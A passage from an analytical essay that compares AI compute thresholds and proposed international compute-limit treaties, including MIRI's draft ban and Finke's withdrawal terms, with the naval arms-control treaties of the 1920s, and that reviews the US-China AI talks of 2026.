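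The revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois apply on top of the compute test, so they can only remove companies from the fuller duties, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger could also add some. However, their trigger could miss a small company with a very good model. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million. The company must have spent far more in total, but a successor could one day build such a model on a modest total budget.

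None of these triggers covers every developer of a dangerous model while exempting every small developer. A low compute line followed by a cheap test, with stricter duties for companies that spend heavily, would probably leave the fewest gaps. It would also cover more than the 5 to 15 developers whose small number made compute thresholds attractive, though most of them would have little to do to comply.

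### Cheap models and submarines

Cheap, capable models can defeat the purpose of a rule about larger models, much as submarines could defeat the purpose of a rule about battleships. A navy with no battleships could still sink merchant ships, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack does not need the largest model if a smaller one is good enough. In both cases, the number of actors able to cause such harm rose while the number able to build battleships or the largest models stayed small.

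But a submarine was useful because it could do what a battleship could not. A cheap model mostly does what an expensive one did some months earlier, and often does it worse, as if a navy could buy last year's battleship for the price of a destroyer. The largest developers therefore keep an advantage in new abilities, including any that help with defence. A regulator who watches them can also see roughly what others will have next, whereas the Admiralty could not predict the next French submarine by studying British battleships.

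Some models trained with little compute also depend on models trained with much more. DeepSeek's comparison shows how much a small model can gain from a stronger model's outputs, so a rule that made large developers guard those outputs might slow some of their imitators. It would do little about better algorithms, which researchers publish, or about strong models whose developers release the weights.

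Treaty limits pushed Japan to put fifteen guns on its "small" cruisers, but there is little evidence that compute thresholds have pushed AI developers towards efficiency in the same way. American export controls gave DeepSeek a simpler reason to economise by restricting the chips it could buy.

The most serious difference between AI models and submarines is how easily models can be copied. Greece had to pay for each boat, train its crew and replace it after about thirteen years, and a boat in the Greek navy was of no use to Peru. Once a developer has published a model, others can copy it for almost nothing, though they still need computers to run it. The companies whose restraint matters may therefore be few, perhaps only the dozen or so able to build a model near the frontier, even when millions of people can misuse their work. That helps a regulator who can reach all of the companies, but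 some may not follow the law even when it covers them. In August 2026 AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a survey of the training-data summaries that the EU Act requires, found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. A navy could tolerate a small neighbour with two submarines, but one company's failure to comply is more serious if it publishes a dangerous model, because the model is then available to everyone.

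## Whether a compute treaty could leave most states out

Unlike California's law, which binds companies whether or not they agree to it, a treaty binds only the states that consent. When France refused to discuss cruisers in 1927, the other powers had to meet without it.

An American statute, however, cannot stop the Chinese government from training a model. Governments that want to limit each other need a treaty. No treaty limits training compute yet, but researchers have proposed some, and two of the proposals refer to the naval treaty of 1922.

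### A draft ban on large training runs

The more detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects AI much more capable than humans to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt development, possibly for decades.

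The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. A model trained before the agreement could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

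The chip limit supports the compute limit, because a group that stayed just below the chip limit could hardly finish a banned run. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s running at an optimistic speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

The notes to the draft cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for making each party declare what it owns and for setting limits below what the parties already have, since the treaty made them scrap dozens of capital ships. The comparison is closer for declarations than for limits. A navy could break up an old battleship, but Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above their limit, many with published weights, and accept that nobody can stop people from using those. Their draft therefore prohibits only large modifications.

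An executive council would run the agreement, and its first members, the United States and China, could each veto any decision. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that the halt must extend to all countries.

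The draft is much harsher on outsiders than the Washington treaty was. In 1922 a state outside the treaty could order a 35,000-ton battleship from a British yard. Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, and sales of other advanced chips would need authorisation. Members could also impose economic sanctions and visa bans and, if a non-member still tried to build superintelligence, take further steps to disrupt the project. Non-members could rent monitored chips inside member states unless the members decided to forbid it.

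Most states would thus have no vote on the council, though the restrictions would still affect them. Peru could ignore the Washington treaty, but a state outside this agreement would have trouble buying chips.

Members could enforce such a refusal because few companies can make the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies, the largest of them South Korean, dominate the specialized memory these chips need. In the 1920s the five treaty powers had nearly all the yards that could build a battleship, but America and China do not control all the equivalent factories. They would also need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, even though none of them is a leading developer of AI models.

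Taiwan would be the hardest to include, because China claims it and few states recognise it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules without signing the treaty. It already does this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, under an inspection arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### How a lower limit brings in more states

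The level of the limit largely determines how many governments have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues' figure of two years on 16 H100s for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP equals about 11,700 chip-days, or 117 chips for 100 days. The table applies this figure to higher limits. Its costs extend the earlier estimate of $30 million to $65 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the home countries come mainly from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

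| Limit (FLOP) | Computing cost of a run at the limit, end of 2026 | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Could intelligence services find that many chips? | Home countries of developers above the limit, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | $30–65 million | 11,700 | Probably | United States |
| 10²⁵ | $3–6.5 million | 1,170 | Unclear | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia |
| 10²⁴ | $300,000–650,000 | 117 | With difficulty | At least these four and the United Arab Emirates |

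If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, an agreement between the United States and China might, for a year or two, cover nearly everyone able to exceed it. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a banned run would cost less than the Greek submarine of 1928 probably did, even before adjusting the submarine's price for inflation, and any state with a well-funded university could host such a run. A run of 10²² FLOP would cost a few thousand dollars, but in most of the world it would still need approval from the inspectors of two foreign governments.

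Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. A treaty with a high limit would need few members. But they estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, so a high limit would cover fewer of the dangerous models every year.

The proposed treaty would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Otherwise, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years, and eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. But researchers need much less equipment than a frontier developer does, and thousands or tens of thousands of people may have the necessary skills. The naval powers never had to stop anyone from studying ship design, whereas this ban would need the help of every government that has such researchers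 in its territory.

### Leaving the agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when parties should be able to relax or leave a compute limit. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, while some states with weaker but still significant AI industries stay out. Finke considers this case pessimistic and expects the signatories to pressure the rest.

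Epoch AI's list for mid-2025 has twelve developers with models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Eleven were based in the assumed signatory states, and the other was Saudi Arabia's Aramco. But the group does not include Taiwan or South Korea, so it covers the developers better than the makers of their chips.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

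The notice period for leaving a compute treaty depends on how fast an outsider could catch up. Finke imagines a state that has just acquired enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest build so far took around four months, and a party should have time to leave the treaty and stay ahead. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, which suited ships that took years to build.

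Four months is reasonable only if the limit is high. Finke assumes a limit near what one large American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. An outsider could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ with little more than a hundred chips, which it could put in an existing building within days.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington treaty. That treaty is poor evidence for omitting the clause, because it let any party end it, and Japan did so to seek a larger share than the treaty allowed, even though no outsider had overtaken Japan. China could make the same complaint about a compute treaty that gave America a permanent lead, and a clause about outsiders would not address it.

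### What America and China agreed in 2026

No government backs either proposal, and the two largest AI powers have agreed to much less. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

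The two governments also agreed on a channel to communicate about serious AI incidents. They did not specify when it would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House statement.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo said the US and China would each first need a domestic system that made AI companies report incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them, he said. That threshold would measure harm or danger, so a company could stay below it with a model of any size. Such a channel can work with two members because it doesn't depend on what other countries build.

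On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue.

The presidents met there on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous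 for major military actions".

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

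Neither government has announced a limit on any category of AI system defined by size, training compute or abilities. The military understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, as the submarine rules of 1922 and 1936 restricted attacks on merchant ships. A commander under attack could break it as easily as a submarine captain could break those rules, and a foreign observer would have even more trouble proving the violation.

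It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but news reports up to early December do not describe a separate session or its results. Officials may have met privately. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three leaders issued a joint statement. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists nuclear risks and energy supplies among the statement's topics, but not AI.

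The only new limit on compute that autumn came from America alone. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The rule also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Scher and colleagues' draft would reverse this policy for members by normally allowing chip sales between them. That could give China a strong reason to join and America a reason to hesitate.

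Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. VOA reports that he said America was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. In 1921, Britain and Japan both had reason to think they would lose a battleship race, so a fixed ratio protected them from something worse. A government that expects to catch up has less to gain from such a bargain. Trump also opposes international limits, and in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

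### Ships and training runs compared

The Washington treaty had no inspectors, but naval attachés could see a battleship in harbour. A very large data centre is also hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, but an outside observer could not easily tell whether its chips were training a banned model or lawfully running an existing one.

Scher and colleagues propose cameras, power measurements, on-site inspectors and repeat runs of declared work. Members could also connect the chips with slow cables, since training requires much faster links than running a model does. These methods may work, but each member would have to accept far more than it did under the naval treaty. Governments would have to admit inspectors to commercial data centres and find some way to check military ones. States might refuse this even if they could accept a public list of battleships.

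AI also changes much faster than navies did. A treaty battleship had to serve for twenty years before its owner could replace it, and the 1922 limits lasted until 1936. A 35,000-ton ship designed in 1936 was better than one designed in 1922, but designers could not deliver the same fighting power each year with a third of the previous year's tonnage.

A compute limit would therefore need frequent revision. The draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately, but the council must approve the change for it to last beyond thirty days. Scher and colleagues want a small council partly because fewer members can decide faster. The other members would have to accept limits that America and China could later tighten without their consent, whereas the five powers of 1922 knew their tonnage limits when they signed.

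Most large AI models belong to companies, so each government would also have to pass laws to carry out its promise, as the United States did after it joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. This means that fairly few governments are essential as long as most developers are American or Chinese. But a company, unlike a battleship, might escape a treaty by moving its staff abroad or renting chips there. A state that stayed out could gain an AI industry by hosting such companies, which largely explains why the draft is so severe towards non-members.

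Because others can copy a published model, a single state outside the treaty is also more dangerous than a small navy was. Scher and colleagues go further, arguing that even one superintelligence created outside the agreement would threaten everyone. On that view, a treaty can safely leave out almost no states.

Their conclusion depends on the danger they have in mind. If the danger is an ordinary increase in cyberattacks, even a partial agreement might help by giving defenders more time. If the first failure could end human life, delaying most developers helps only if the delay is long enough for someone to find a solution.

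### Who might take France's position

In 1921, France accepted limits on battleships but opposed them on submarines. A state in a similar position on AI would have efficient developers but too few chips to compete in the largest training runs. It might accept a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which would mostly restrict other states, but oppose a ban on those above 10²⁴.

China fits part of this description, since export controls limit its supply of chips and developers such as DeepSeek have learned to use less compute. It would have a reason to oppose restrictions on small training runs. But China is also one of the two leaders, and neither proposal could work without it, so it could bargain for a higher limit as a member of the agreement.

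France itself, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia fit better in another way, because each has a developer that could not keep pace with the largest American ones but has trained a model above 10²⁴. A ban on training above that level would leave these states dependent on existing models or on whatever America and China allowed. France's support for a higher EU threshold was about regulatory burdens, so it does not show what France would do in treaty talks.

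All of this is inference, since no government is known to have defended small training runs the way France defended submarines. The closest statement comes from Scher and colleagues, who write in the notes to their draft that they expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including France, and other powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests.

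A state that took this position would usually have less bargaining power than France had. France could build submarines in its own yards without Britain's consent, but a French or Saudi AI developer needs chips made in other countries. The countries with the factories would be harder to overrule. In 1921, Theodore Roosevelt Jr. could advise his government to put aside the Dutch request for submarine tonnage. The Dutch would be much harder to ignore in talks on compute, because restricting the supply of AI chips requires control over the chipmaking machines that the Dutch company ASML makes.
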